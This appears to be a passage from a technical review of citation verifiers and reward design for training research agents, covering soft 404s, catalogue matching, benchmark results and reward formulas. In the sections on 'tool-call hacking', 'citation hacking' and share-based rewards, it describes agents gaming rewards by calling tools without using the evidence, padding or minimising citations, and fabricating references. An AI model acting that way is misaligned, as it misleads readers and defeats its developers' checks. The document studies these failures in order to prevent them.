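A soft 404 is an error page that the server sends with a 200 code. If the newspaper in citation E is set up this way, the invented address would open a page saying that the article can't be found, but a verifier that checks only the code would accept the citation. A catch-all redirect, which sends every unknown address to a page such as the newspaper's home page, has the same effect because that page returns 200.

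Some websites return a success code (200) for pages that don't exist, or redirect those requests to another page. A verifier can test for both by requesting a second address on the same website, made of random letters. If this request also returns 200, or ends at the same page as the cited URL, a success code from that site is not evidence that the cited page exists. The test requires one extra request per website and catches only sites that treat all unknown addresses alike.

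A parked domain is registered but unused, and often shows a page of advertisements. If a small charity closes and lets its domain lapse, a new owner may show the same advertisements at every address on it. The verifier then accepts citations to the charity's old reports and to any report that a model invents at that domain. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) distinguishes link rot, in which an address stops working, from content drift, in which the content at an address changes. A status code doesn't show whether the content has changed, so the verifier has to compare the page with the cited title or with an archived copy.

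An invented address can also become real later, if somebody registers the domain or creates the page. The evidence that people do this is thin. CXL's *Turning hallucinated AI citations into content ideas*, a guide for marketers, advises site owners to look for content ideas in the invented addresses that bring visitors to their 404 pages. It doesn't describe anyone registering an invented domain. If an owner followed the advice and put a new page at the invented address, the fabricated citation would pass the check. The date of the first snapshot could reveal some of these cases, if the verifier knows when the model wrote the answer.

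### What to do with an undecided link

The simplest remedy is to retry, because many failures are temporary. Onweller and colleagues allow five retries, five seconds apart, and Chapekis and colleagues spread their attempts over almost four weeks. Retries can't take weeks during training, but verdicts can be saved and reused so that two rollouts citing the same page at different times don't receive different scores. An automated browser can settle some of the remaining cases. Rao and colleagues used one in their audit to classify 43 percent of the undecided links as live or dead.

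The developers have to choose a rule for the others, and the score depends on that choice. In the helmet example, the verifier finds A and D live, B archived, C undecided and E without any record. If only live links count, the first five citations score 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. Dropping C from the count gives 2 out of 4, or 50 percent, and also accepting the archived copy of B gives 3 out of 4, or 75 percent. If B is accepted and C stays in the count for half a point, the score is 3.5 out of 5, or 70 percent.

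If a publisher's site blocks the verifier, counting the citation as a failure would discourage the agent from citing that publisher's journals, including medical journals it needs to answer a question about head injuries. Leaving the citation out of the score avoids this, but then the agent loses nothing by inventing an article on the same site. Half credit is riskier still, since an invented address on a blocked site would earn more than one on an open site. The verifier can reduce the problem by looking up the article's title or DOI in a catalogue of scholarly work, which doesn't depend on the publisher's website.

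Accepting archived copies is easier to defend, because a snapshot with the right content is direct evidence that the page existed. The verifier should still check the content, since the archive can also contain soft 404s. The agent can cite the snapshot so that readers have something to open. Archive lookups can also be blocked. The Internet Archive has apologised for sometimes blocking real people with its defences against abusive bots, and an automated verifier that sends thousands of requests is at least as likely to be blocked. The verifier should record a blocked lookup as undecided, because treating it as a missing snapshot would misclassify B as a hallucinated link instead of a stale one.

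## Checking whether a cited title or DOI names a real work

Many citations have no URL, only a title, authors, a year and perhaps a DOI. A verifier can look these details up in a catalogue of published work, but no catalogue is complete. Citations to real works also often differ from the catalogue's record in small ways, so the verifier needs a rule for how close a match has to be.

### What a working DOI proves

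The first part of a DOI identifies the organisation that registered it, and that organisation chooses the rest. The publisher gives the registry a record of the document that includes its title, authors, year and journal. Crossref, a large registry for scholarly work, holds more than 140 million of these records, and a verifier can request them directly.

A DOI that resolves is registered to a document, but that document may not be the one cited, as in Ansari's "identifier hijacking". Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) include a similar category, "hybrid fabrication", in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for programs that check references. They also tested a program that checks only whether DOIs resolve. It caught 21.8 percent of the faulty references on the benchmark's main test, partly because it can't test a reference that has no DOI. Only 46 percent of the benchmark's genuine references have one.

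A DOI that fails to resolve doesn't prove that the work is invented, because a mistyped digit in a real article's DOI can also make it fail. To tell a typo from an invented work, the verifier has to check the citation's other details against catalogue records.

### How a bibliographic verifier works

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free web tool that makes this comparison. One of the training runs discussed later used a version of the tool. It first removes leftover formatting commands from the citation. If the citation is in a structured format, the tool also separates the title, authors, journal and year.

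A verifier with a DOI can start by fetching the DOI's record. CheckIfExist's published algorithm instead searches Crossref for the citation's text and takes the top three results. If Crossref returns no results, it searches Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of over 200 million papers.

To compare two titles, the tool converts them to lower case and strips out everything except letters and digits. It then counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other, a number known as the Levenshtein distance:

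*similarity = 1 − Levenshtein distance / length of the longer title*

The author score is the share of family names in the record that also appear in the citation. The tool also looks for capitalised words in the citation that match nothing in the record and treats them as possible invented authors.

If a structured citation matches well on every field, its confidence score is the average of the scores for title, authors, journal and year, with a bonus of up to 10 points when several catalogues agree on the authors. If the title score is above 80 but the author score is below 90, the formula is

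*confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)*

The tool subtracts 20 points for a title or author mismatch, and 10 to 20 for a wrong journal or for each author who appears to be invented. If the best match scores below 70 or shows any problem, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It then adds 10 points if at least two authors appear in all three catalogues. It reports that the work exists if the best match scores above 50.

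Abbonato chose these thresholds and penalties by trying them on valid references and known hallucinations, but reports no accuracy test. The published algorithm could wrongly reject real papers. It counts an author as confirmed only if all three catalogues list the name and treats every other name as suspect, so if a real paper is missing from one catalogue, all of its authors are treated as suspect.

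The tool also waits 0.8 seconds between references to stay within the catalogues' limits on automated use. At that rate, eight rollouts with 20 citations each would take more than two minutes to check, which is another reason to save and reuse verdicts.

### Working through citation F

Citation F in the bicycle helmet example has a real article's title and authors but another paper's DOI. Suppose the article is "Bicycle Helmets and Injury", by two authors, and the citation also has the right journal and year. A text search finds the article in Crossref. The titles are identical, both family names appear in the citation, and the journal and year agree, so all four fields and their average score 100. CheckIfExist would report that the work exists.

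Now suppose the verifier looks up the DOI and finds a paper called "Frost on Roofs", by different people. Without spaces, the cited title has 23 characters and this one has 12, and turning one into the other takes 21 edits. The title similarity is 1 − 21/23, or about 9 percent, and the author score is zero. The cited work exists, but the DOI leads to a different paper.

The verifier has to look up both the title and the DOI to recognize a real article cited with the wrong DOI. A search by title alone would miss the wrong DOI, and a lookup of the DOI alone would make the article look invented. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) lists the DOI among the fields CheckIfExist compares, but the tool's published formulas have no term for it.

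Small differences between titles are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues give the example of a citation to "Attention Is All You Want", when the real paper is "Attention Is All You Need". The titles differ by four edits in 21 characters, so their similarity is 81 percent, just above the threshold at which CheckIfExist treats titles as close. If the other three fields are correct, the average is 95, or 75 after the penalty for a title mismatch. Lowering the threshold would accept more invented titles, while raising it would reject real articles whose titles the model slightly misquoted.

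### Cases that are hard to match

The table applies CheckIfExist's formulas to six difficult citations, counting a field that doesn't match as zero and leaving out bonuses and penalties.

| Citation | What the search may find | Score | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint cited with the journal's details | Only the preprint's record | 50 | Real |
| Real article, wrong year | The article | 75 | Real, with an error |
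| Real title, other authors | The article | 50 | Depends on the authors |
| Printed book | Nothing, or a review of the book | None, or low | Real |
| Unreported court decision | Nothing | None | Real |
| Paper posted last week | Nothing yet | None | Real |

The wrong year does little harm because the other details still identify the article. The preprint narrowly fails because the score has to be above 50. A verifier can allow for such differences, as *CiteAudit* does when a preprint has later appeared in a journal. But models also attach conference names to preprints that no conference accepted, so the verifier has to look for a record of the published version.

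A printed book often has no DOI, and a search may return a journal's review of it, which has the same title but a different author. CheckIfExist's rule about capitalised words could also count the publisher's name in the citation as an invented author. A library catalogue would be a better place to look for the book. For a new paper, the preprint server that hosts it is better than a catalogue that hasn't added it yet.

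Scholarly catalogues don't cover US case law, so Naboulsi searched CourtListener, an archive of court opinions, and recorded an unmatched case as unverifiable instead of fabricated. CourtListener lacks many unreported state decisions (those that don't appear in the published volumes of court reports), so the study's questions cover only federal courts.

The verdict on a citation that gives a real title with other authors depends on Naboulsi's distinction between metadata errors and fabrications. A wrong year or venue is a metadata error, while a real title with another real work's authors is a fabrication, because no work has that title and those authors. A misspelt name would still point to the original article, so under this rule the verifier has to identify the cited authors as well as notice that they don't match.

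### How often lookups alone are right

Naboulsi found that database lookups agreed with hand-checked labels on only 46 percent of 50 citations. Because 88 percent of the sample was real, a program that called every citation real would have done much better. In some of the disagreements, the lookup may have returned "unverifiable" rather than wrongly calling a real work fake. Lookups often can't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one that the databases don't cover.

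Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96 percent, only four citations better than labeling every citation real. In the main experiment, lookups classed 31,980 of 40,840 citations as fabricated or unverifiable, and the language model then judged about 43 percent of those to be real. Naboulsi checked 45 of these reversals by hand and found 43 correct.

Lookups also accepted fabricated references, which made up 8 of the 20 citations they passed in a later hand-checked sample. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22 to 61 percent. This can happen when a wrong identifier leads to another real work, as in citation F.

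### What tests of verifiers found

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine and the rest have one of 14 types of error. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty references by altering real ones, and took 108 from actual cases. In their main test, twelve language models judged 1,119 of the references without looking anything up, and the share of genuine references they wrongly flagged varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 5.0 percent of genuine references but caught only 47.6 percent of faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 16.1 percent and caught 91.6 percent, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about as many but wrongly flagged 70.2 percent. Most models struggled most with swapped authors and with titles that were wrong by a word or two.

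With up to five database searches per reference, GPT-5.1 increased the share of faulty references it caught from 83.7 to 96.7 percent, but its false rejection rate also rose, from 41.1 to 47.8 percent. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Kim and colleagues recalculated the results for three databases and found that flagging a reference after any single miss gave a false rejection rate of 73 percent. Flagging it only when all three had no match reduced the rate to 5 percent.

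Their best system applies this lesson by having a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, settle the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model with search tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99.0 percent of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of genuine ones. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat these figures as an upper limit. Under a narrower definition of hallucination, in which flagging a real work with wrong details counts as a false alarm, bibtex-updater alone does better than the two-stage system.

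References altered by researchers may be easier to judge than those in ordinary papers. *CiteAudit* tested verifiers on 3,586 genuine and 2,500 altered references, then on 2,889 genuine and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources. Under its strict rule, any inconsistent field makes a reference fake, except for differences such as the one between a preprint and its published version. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the genuine references in the first set but 48 percent (1,379) of those in the second. The false-positive rate for GPTZero's commercial checker rose from 17 to 47 percent.

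*CiteAudit* argues that its altered references are realistic because GPTZero caught 72 percent of the fakes in both sets. That comparison doesn't cover the genuine references, where the false rejections occurred. The paper's own system, which searches the web and then Google Scholar, was much more consistent. On the second set it caught 444 of the 467 faulty references and wrongly flagged 149 (5 percent) of the genuine ones. The same people built the system and the benchmark, so an independent test might give a less favourable result.

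Badalova and Mayr, of the German social science institute GESIS, tested five research tools developed by others. They checked 104 references from three scholarly documents by hand and found that 71 were real and 33 were problematic. Some of the problematic references had wrong details, some could not be verified, and some cited works that do not exist.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
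|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |

Even the most cautious tool wrongly flagged 28 percent of the real references, and CheckIfExist wrongly flagged 48 percent. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to incomplete records, limited database coverage and mistakes in extracting references from PDFs. Some of the PDF errors wouldn't occur in training, because the verifier can read the model's text directly. The sample is small, and 65 of its references come from one document, so the tools could rank differently on other papers.

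Conferences have had the same difficulty. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, screened its 2026 submissions with an automated reference checker and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without review. According to Kim and colleagues, who don't give a figure, the organisers reported a significant false-positive rate. At a conference most references are real, so even a low false rejection rate produces many false alarms. If *p* is the share of references that are faulty, *d* the share of those that the verifier catches and *f* its false rejection rate, then

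*share of flagged references that are faulty = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))*

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *d* is 0.476 and *f* is 0.05. If 2 percent of references are faulty, only 16 percent of its flags are correct. If half are faulty, as might happen early in training when a model answers from memory, about 90 percent are correct. If the verifier's error rates stay the same, a growing share of penalties falls on real references as training removes the fabricated ones.

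### Which real sources the check rejects

False rejections depend on what the catalogues cover, so they bias the reward towards well-covered kinds of source rather than only adding noise. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, and that Semantic Scholar is strong in computer science and biomedicine. OpenAlex has the broadest coverage of the three, including work in languages other than English, but the quality of its records varies. HalluCiteChecker uses only three databases, which cover computational linguistics, computer science and arXiv preprints, so a real article on road safety would probably fail its check.

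Naboulsi's results also differ by field. Among citations that lookups had classed as fabricated or unverifiable, the language model judged 57 percent of the legal ones to be real, compared with 34 percent of those from the academic questions and 27 percent of the medical ones. The legal figure may be too high, because a quick web search can confirm a case's name without confirming the cited volume and page.

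A work in another language can fail the check even when the catalogue includes it. The citation may translate the title while the record keeps the original, and the two may share few letters. Names from other alphabets can have several Latin spellings. A program that keeps only unaccented Latin letters when it cleans titles will erase a Chinese title entirely. The main HALLMARK references are all in English, so the benchmark can't measure how often these problems cause false rejections.

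A check is also more likely to reject a genuine reference if the work is new. Without looking anything up, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1 percent of genuine references in HALLMARK's main test, which mostly date from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9 percent of genuine references from 2024 and 2025. Searching may not help, because Kim and colleagues found that databases also lag behind recent publications.

A training reward based on such a verifier would teach a model to avoid the kinds of sources the verifier tends to reject. Suppose the verifier rejects 5 percent of real journal articles and 60 percent of real court decisions, and the model loses one point for each rejected citation. The model then loses an average of 0.05 points for citing a real article and 0.6 for citing a real decision. When answering questions about helmet laws, it would score higher by citing articles that discuss the court decisions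 instead of the decisions themselves. More generally, it would learn to prefer English-language journal articles with DOIs to books, government reports, regional journals and very recent papers, even when these other sources are better evidence.

As with blocked websites, leaving unmatched sources out of the score removes this pressure but lets the model invent court cases without penalty. Developers can avoid much of the problem by choosing catalogues that suit the document, such as CourtListener for US federal cases and library catalogues for books. Before training, they can also measure how often the verifier rejects real sources of each kind.

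### Whether invented references are entering the catalogues

The audit of 111 million references found that Google Scholar already contains entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Any catalogue that creates records from reference lists could contain such entries too.

Abbonato makes the broader claim that fabricated references are being "laundered" into the scholarly record as papers with undisclosed AI-written text gather citations. The paper has no data on index records to support this claim. Citations to a paper that contains invented references don't by themselves create records for the invented works. Crossref's records come from the publishers that register DOIs, so a mention in a reference list shouldn't create one there. OpenAlex combines data from Crossref, PubMed, arXiv and other repositories, so it is harder to judge how exposed it is to records of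 invented works.

The risk is greatest for verifiers that rely on Google Scholar, such as the system in *CiteAudit*. They can reduce it by accepting an entry only if it leads to the document itself, a publisher's page, or a record that doesn't come from another paper's reference list.

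## Limiting citations to documents the agent retrieved

It is often impossible to tell from websites and catalogues whether a document exists, but an agent's developers can log everything its searches return. A verifier can then compare each citation with the log instead of sending a request to a publisher's server. Developers can also prevent the agent from citing anything outside the log.

### Provenance and existence

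A citation has provenance if the agent retrieved the cited document while working on the question. A citation that the model produced from its training alone has no provenance, even if the work exists. Citation F in the bicycle helmet example is one of these, since it names a real article that none of the agent's searches returned.

Citation F names a real article that the model remembered but did not retrieve, so it fails along with the invented URL (E). F counts as a false rejection if the developers treat every source outside the log as fabricated. An accepted link may also fail to open, because search indexes contain dead pages.

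### Citing by identifier

Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, an agent that cites sources by identifier and so never has to write a URL. Whenever a tool returns a passage, the software gives it a unique identifier and stores both. In the final answer, the model wraps each factual claim in a tag that contains the identifiers of the passages cited for it. The software then looks up those identifiers and adds a list of the matching sources.

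An invented URL can't appear as a citation in this system, because the search tool supplies the details of each source. The model can still invent an identifier, but the store of retrieved documents will have no entry for it, so the software can delete or flag the citation.

A small copying error is harder to catch. In one answer that Shao and colleagues reproduce, about a gene variant, the identifiers look like "00907dd4-9", apparently a code for the search followed by the number of the result. If the model wrote 8 instead of the final 9, the citation would probably lead to another real passage from the same search.

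The store also keeps the exact text the agent saw, which makes it easier to judge later whether the source supports the claim. To evaluate systems that cite only URLs, Shao and colleagues had to download the pages again, and by then pages can be blocked or changed.

### DR Tulu's reward for valid identifiers

During training, Shao and colleagues reward the model for citing identifiers that are in the store:

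*citation-format reward = distinct cited identifiers found in the store / distinct identifiers cited*

The reward is zero if the answer cites nothing. It is part of a larger citation reward that also scores support for the answer's claims. The answer earns a separate reward for including at least one citation tag, whatever identifier the tag contains.

Suppose the agent answers the helmet question using one passage from each of sources A to D. It cites A three times and the others once each, then makes up identifiers for two more sources, E and F. The answer cites six distinct identifiers, four of which are in the store, so the reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. Citing A repeatedly doesn't change the reward, but two passages from the same page would count separately because they have different identifiers. If the agent drops E and F, the reward rises to 1, even though D is still irrelevant to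 the sentence that cites it.

This check only compares two lists, but judging whether a cited document supports a claim requires many calls to another language model. Those calls slowed training so much that Shao and colleagues switched off the whole citation reward after 650 steps, when it no longer seemed to help. They switched it back on for the last 650 of the 4,000 steps because citation quality had dropped.

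They also continued training two copies of the model from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. Neither result isolates the effect of the identifier check, which takes little enough compute to leave on throughout training.

### Making the agent choose a retrieved paper

In *ATTRICITE*, the agent can cite only a paper that its searches returned and that the software has matched to a Semantic Scholar record. It has five actions in which to search, inspect papers, ask for more of the passage's context, and finally select a paper. The agent outputs the matched record instead of writing a reference, so it can't add a wrong year or a false author.

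The reward is 1 if the agent selects the paper that the passage's author cited and 0 otherwise, with no term for whether the paper exists. The researchers remove the paper containing the passage from the search results, since the agent could otherwise find the answer in its bibliography. They leave testing whether the selected paper supports the passage to a later stage.

### Checking a written reference list against the search log

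Some agents have to produce a conventional reference list. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to write peer reviews of computer science papers and another to write the authors' replies. Both agents write their references as ordinary text, and a verifier checks them afterwards. The citation reward is the sum of two scores.

The first score compares the citations in the text with the reference list. It starts at +1 if the two match exactly and at −1 if they don't, as when a review cites sources 1 to 4 but lists only three. The verifier subtracts 0.6 for duplicate entries and 0.3 for numbers out of sequence. It also penalises more than 3.5 citations per listed source. The agents usually have to list two to five works.

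The second score checks external grounding. The title and arXiv identifier of every reference must match a paper in the agent's search log. If one reference fails, the whole answer receives −1. A list with three retrieved papers and one real paper that the model remembered correctly but did not retrieve therefore gets the same score as a list of four invented papers.

Su and colleagues compared their review-writing agent with four models they had not trained, all with the same search tool. They don't give the score for a fully grounded list, so the shares in the last column are calculated from the average scores on the assumption that it is +1.

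| Model | Average grounding score | Implied share of reviews with an ungrounded reference |
|---|---|---|
| InternReviewer | 0.86 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.46 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −0.66 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.78 | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B (InternReviewer before training) | −0.82 | 91% |

The last column also counts references that name a real paper the agent didn't retrieve or that get a retrieved paper's title wrong, so it is not a fabrication rate. Still, the drop from 91 to 7 percent shows that a model can learn to keep to its search results even when it writes the references itself. The model learned to match its citations to its list within about 100 training steps, while the grounding score rose slowly over the whole run of about 800 steps. Su and colleagues acknowledge that fabricated citations still occur occasionally.

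The human annotators don't seem to have given grounding much weight. They preferred GPT-5.2's reviews to human-written ones in 90 percent of comparisons, and InternReviewer's in 85 percent.

### Whether an existence reward is still needed

If the software fills in every source from its own store, no citation can name a document that the agent didn't retrieve. This holds for every answer, in training and after release, whereas a reward only makes fabrication less likely. The restriction also avoids the false rejections caused by blocked websites and incomplete catalogues. *ATTRICITE* makes a version of this argument, on the grounds that every answer corresponds to an indexed record. In such a system, a separate reward for citing sources that exist would add almost nothing.

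Many products don't restrict citations this way, however. The invented URLs that Rao and colleagues found show that some commercial systems let the model write URLs freely. The restriction is also part of the software, so it no longer applies if someone runs the same model without search tools. The model then has no store to cite from, and a reward for valid identifiers has not taught it to avoid inventing titles. Even with the store, the model can mention an invented study in its prose, where a check on citation tags won't find it.

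A valid identifier also shows very little about how the agent used the source. The agent may write a claim from memory and then attach the identifier of a passage on roughly the same subject. In the answer about the gene variant, DR Tulu writes that catalogues of variants emphasise the need for laboratory tests of how such variants behave, and cites a page titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". The page may make that point, but its title suggests a plain list of variants. The reward for valid identifiers would give this citation full credit either way.

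The agent may also have seen only a fragment of the source. DR Tulu's web search returns short extracts with their own identifiers, and the model can cite one without opening the page. An extract from a helmet study might report fewer head injuries but cut off before the sentence that limits the finding to children. When only a title is available, Shao and colleagues instruct the judge in one of their evaluation prompts to count the source as supporting a claim if the title suggests that the paper is relevant.

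Finally, a retrieved document can contain fabricated references. If the agent reads a review article that cites an invented helmet trial, it can describe the trial and cite the review. The review is real and its identifier is valid, but the reader is still told about a trial that never took place. Google Scholar also has entries for works that don't exist. If a search tool that covers Google Scholar returned one of these entries, the software would give the invented work a valid identifier.

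### Calling tools without using the evidence

An agent can earn a high reward in training by calling its tools in the right format and giving correct answers, even if its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this "tool-call hacking" in *Proof-of-Use*.

Their main example is DeepResearcher, an agent whose developers rewarded it only for correct formatting and answers. Ma and colleagues retrained it with a larger set of tools and found that 94.6 percent of its calls went to web search and 3.2 percent to the browser that opens pages. They regard this as severe tool-call hacking. The agent rarely opened a page, but it could still have used the extracts in its search results.

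A second test shows more directly whether the agent uses the evidence. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and left the structure intact. DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information it was searching for. Ma and colleagues describe this behaviour as consistent, but they give one example and don't report how often it occurred.

These results concern agents that call tools without using the evidence. They don't show agents learning to cite evidence falsely, because DeepResearcher's rewards didn't cover citations. The same incentive would apply to citations if a reward tested only whether the identifiers were valid.

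Ma and colleagues include such a test in their own training method. After each tool response, the agent has to state whether the response was helpful and, if it was, cite the identifiers of the useful passages. A step earns +1 if the tags are well formed, the citations are consistent with the agent's statement, and every cited identifier appears in the tool response. Otherwise it earns −1. The rollout's reward is the average over these steps, or zero if the agent answers without calling a tool.

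Because a model could pass this test by copying any identifier, a second reward tests whether the verdict depends on the text. The training program swaps the cited passages for unrelated text, keeps the rest of the response, and measures how likely the model now is to call it helpful:

*reward = probability of "helpful" before the swap − probability after it*

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6. If it stays at 0.9, the reward is zero, although every identifier is as valid as before. When the model's verdict is "not helpful", the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability instead.

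A third reward scores the final answer, at first on how well the cited evidence supports it and increasingly on correctness as training progresses.

With these rewards, the new agent answered 67.2 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly, according to a model judge, compared with 61.7 percent for the retrained DeepResearcher. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the scores were 78.0 and 67.4 percent. Both datasets supplied training questions, but the new agent also did better on all five of the other general question sets.

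These scores measure whether the agent's answers are correct, not whether it cites honestly. The new agent also differed in several ways, including fine-tuning on examples from GPT-5, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one reward contributed. The swap test measures the model's verdict on a passage, not the claims in its final answer, so it wouldn't detect an agent that judged passages carefully but wrote the answer from memory.

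### What the restriction costs

An agent that may cite only documents it retrieved can't cite a well-known work until it retrieves that work, even if the model could generate every detail correctly without searching. For citation F, the agent would have to search for the helmet article by title, which would also give it the right DOI. This takes at least one more search, and agents can make only a limited number. Shao and colleagues cap DR Tulu at ten tool calls per answer.

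In *ATTRICITE*, the cited paper appeared in the trained agent's search results for 68.1 percent of the test passages, across three runs. When it appeared, the agent selected it 87.7 percent of the time, for an overall accuracy of 59.8 percent. For the other 31.9 percent of passages, the agent could not have given the right answer even if its model had recognised the paper from the passage alone.

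The researchers kept only passages whose cited paper appeared in the top 20 results of at least one simple search, so the loss could be larger in ordinary use. Training reduced the loss. Before training, the same model found the paper only 58.6 percent of the time. Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to have come from better searching.

The restriction also makes the reward depend on a search engine whose results change. Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice and compared the top ten results. The two lists shared about 7.7 results when the queries were almost simultaneous, and 6.0 when they were a week apart. Two rollouts could therefore search for an article in the same words and cite it equally well, but only one would have retrieved it. Reusing saved results when a query is repeated, as DR Tulu's software does, reduces this problem during training.

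Search services can also fail altogether. Shao and colleagues ran out of search credits during training, and for some steps their web search tool returned only errors. An agent with an empty store scores zero on the citation-format reward whatever it does. The model's overall performance still kept improving.

The sources an agent can cite depend on what its search tool covers. Su and colleagues' index contains 593,092 computer science papers from arXiv, so their agents can't cite a statistics textbook or an article that appeared only in a journal. To keep later work out of the reviews, the search tool also hides papers posted less than 120 days before the conference's submission deadline. If the model knows a relevant paper from that period, citing it is penalized as heavily as citing an invented one.

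Another part of the reward discourages the extra search needed to find a remembered paper. The agent gets +1 for one or two searches and −0.6 for more. If it has already searched twice, a third search lowers its reward by 1.6 points, and citing the paper without finding it adds the −1 penalty for an ungrounded reference. The agent therefore usually gets the highest reward by leaving the paper out, even if it is the most relevant one. Developers who want agents to cite remembered papers could exempt searches for a specific title from the limit.

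## Turning the check into a reward and what each formula encourages

A verifier passes or fails each citation, but training needs a single number for the whole answer. The formula that combines the results affects whether the model learns to drop doubtful references or to keep them and add safe ones.

The table gives four common reward formulas. *V* is the number of citations that pass, *I* is the number that fail, and *N* is the total. λ (lambda) is the penalty for a failure, relative to one point for a pass. The last column shows the bicycle helmet answer's score with λ = 2 and a careful verifier, which passes A to D and fails the invented URL (E) and the article with the wrong DOI (F).

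| Form | Formula | Helmet answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | *V* − λ*I* | 0 |
| Share | *V* / *N* | 0.67 |
| Share with a heavier penalty | (*V* − λ*I*) / *N* | 0 |
| Gate | 1 if every citation passes, otherwise 0 | 0 |

### The sum and the threshold for citing

Under the sum, each citation changes the score independently of the others. Suppose a reference has probability *p* of being valid. Citing it earns 1 with probability *p* and costs λ with probability 1 − *p*, while leaving it out earns nothing. Citing therefore pays on average when

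*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, or equivalently *p* > λ / (1 + λ)

For λ = 2 the threshold is 2/3. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for tests. If a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores zero, answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. (They pair a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model in training has to learn the threshold from its scores.

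A verifier that rejects real references raises the threshold. If it rejects a share *f* of them and never accepts an invented one, a reference passes with probability *p*(1 − *f*), so citing pays when

*p* > λ / [(1 + λ)(1 − *f*)]

In a 2026 Stanford course report, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal trained Llama models with GRPO to cite real medical references from memory. The verifier, adapted from CheckIfExist, wrongly rejected about 7.7 percent of real references. This error rate raises the confidence threshold for citing from 0.67 to about 0.72 when λ = 2, and from 0.90 to 0.975 when λ = 9. With λ above about 12, the model would lose reward on average by citing even a reference it was certain of.

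These figures use an average false-rejection rate, but the rate varies by kind of source. With λ = 2, if the verifier rejects more than a third of real sources of some kind, citing one loses points on average, even when the model is certain it exists. In the earlier invented example, the verifier rejected 60 percent of real court decisions, so a model certain of a decision would expect 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.8 points for citing it. False acceptances lower the confidence a model needs before citing raises its expected score. If Goyal's verifier had also accepted 20 percent of invented references, this threshold would be about 0.65.

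The sum has no upper limit, so it encourages a model to add any reference that is likely to pass. If the verifier accepts every retrieved document, an agent gets the highest score by citing all of them. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking". It describes a reward for search agents that gives credit when the cited documents cover every step of the reasoning. An agent could maximise that credit in the same way, so a language model also penalises irrelevant citations.

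### The share and the incentive to cite one safe work

Dividing by the number of citations removes the reward for volume, but it also changes which extra citations raise the reward. An extra citation that passes with probability *p* changes the expected share of citations that pass from *V*/*N* to (*V* + *p*)/(*N* + 1), which is higher only if *p* is greater than the answer's current share, *V*/*N*.

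If only one of an answer's seven references passes, any further reference with more than a one-in-seven chance of passing raises the expected score. If an answer's only reference is certain to pass, the share is already 1 and a second reference can only lower it. A model can therefore get a perfect score by citing one work it is sure of and leaving the rest of the answer without sources.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found a similar problem when they rewarded answers for the share of their factual claims that web searches supported. The model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers, since one correct fact scores as well as fifty. Their final reward uses a smoothed share, which adds 1 to the denominator:

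*smoothed share = supported claims / (all claims + 1)*

Under this formula, an answer with one valid reference scores 1/2, or 0.50, and an answer with nine valid references out of ten scores 9/11, or 0.82. Adding a citation now raises the expected score if *p* is greater than *V*/(*N* + 1), which is 0.5 after one reference and 0.9 after nine, if all are valid. But an answer without citations scores zero, so the first citation raises the expected score however unlikely it is to be real. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that the smoothed share also gives a longer answer a higher score than a shorter one with the same proportion of supported claims. The change weakens the incentive to cite very little but creates a small incentive to cite more.

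### Goyal's double penalty

Goyal's reward is a share with a heavier penalty for failures, plus a small term for coverage:

*R* = (*V* − 2*I*)/*N* − 0.1 × (sentences without a citation / all sentences)

Goyal uses the double penalty to ensure that an answer needs mostly real references to score above zero, and the coverage term to discourage confident statements without sources. An answer that cites nothing gets *R* = −1, which is meant to stop the model from avoiding penalties by leaving out citations.

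The formula has consequences that Goyal's report does not discuss, and the analysis here is separate from it. Let *v* be the valid share, *V*/*N*. The invalid share is then 1 − *v*, so the first term is

*v* − 2(1 − *v*) = 3*v* − 2

This is the plain share, multiplied by 3 and lowered by 2. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels both changes:

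[(3*v* − 2) − (3 × average *v* − 2)] / (3 × standard deviation of *v*) = (*v* − average *v*) / standard deviation of *v*

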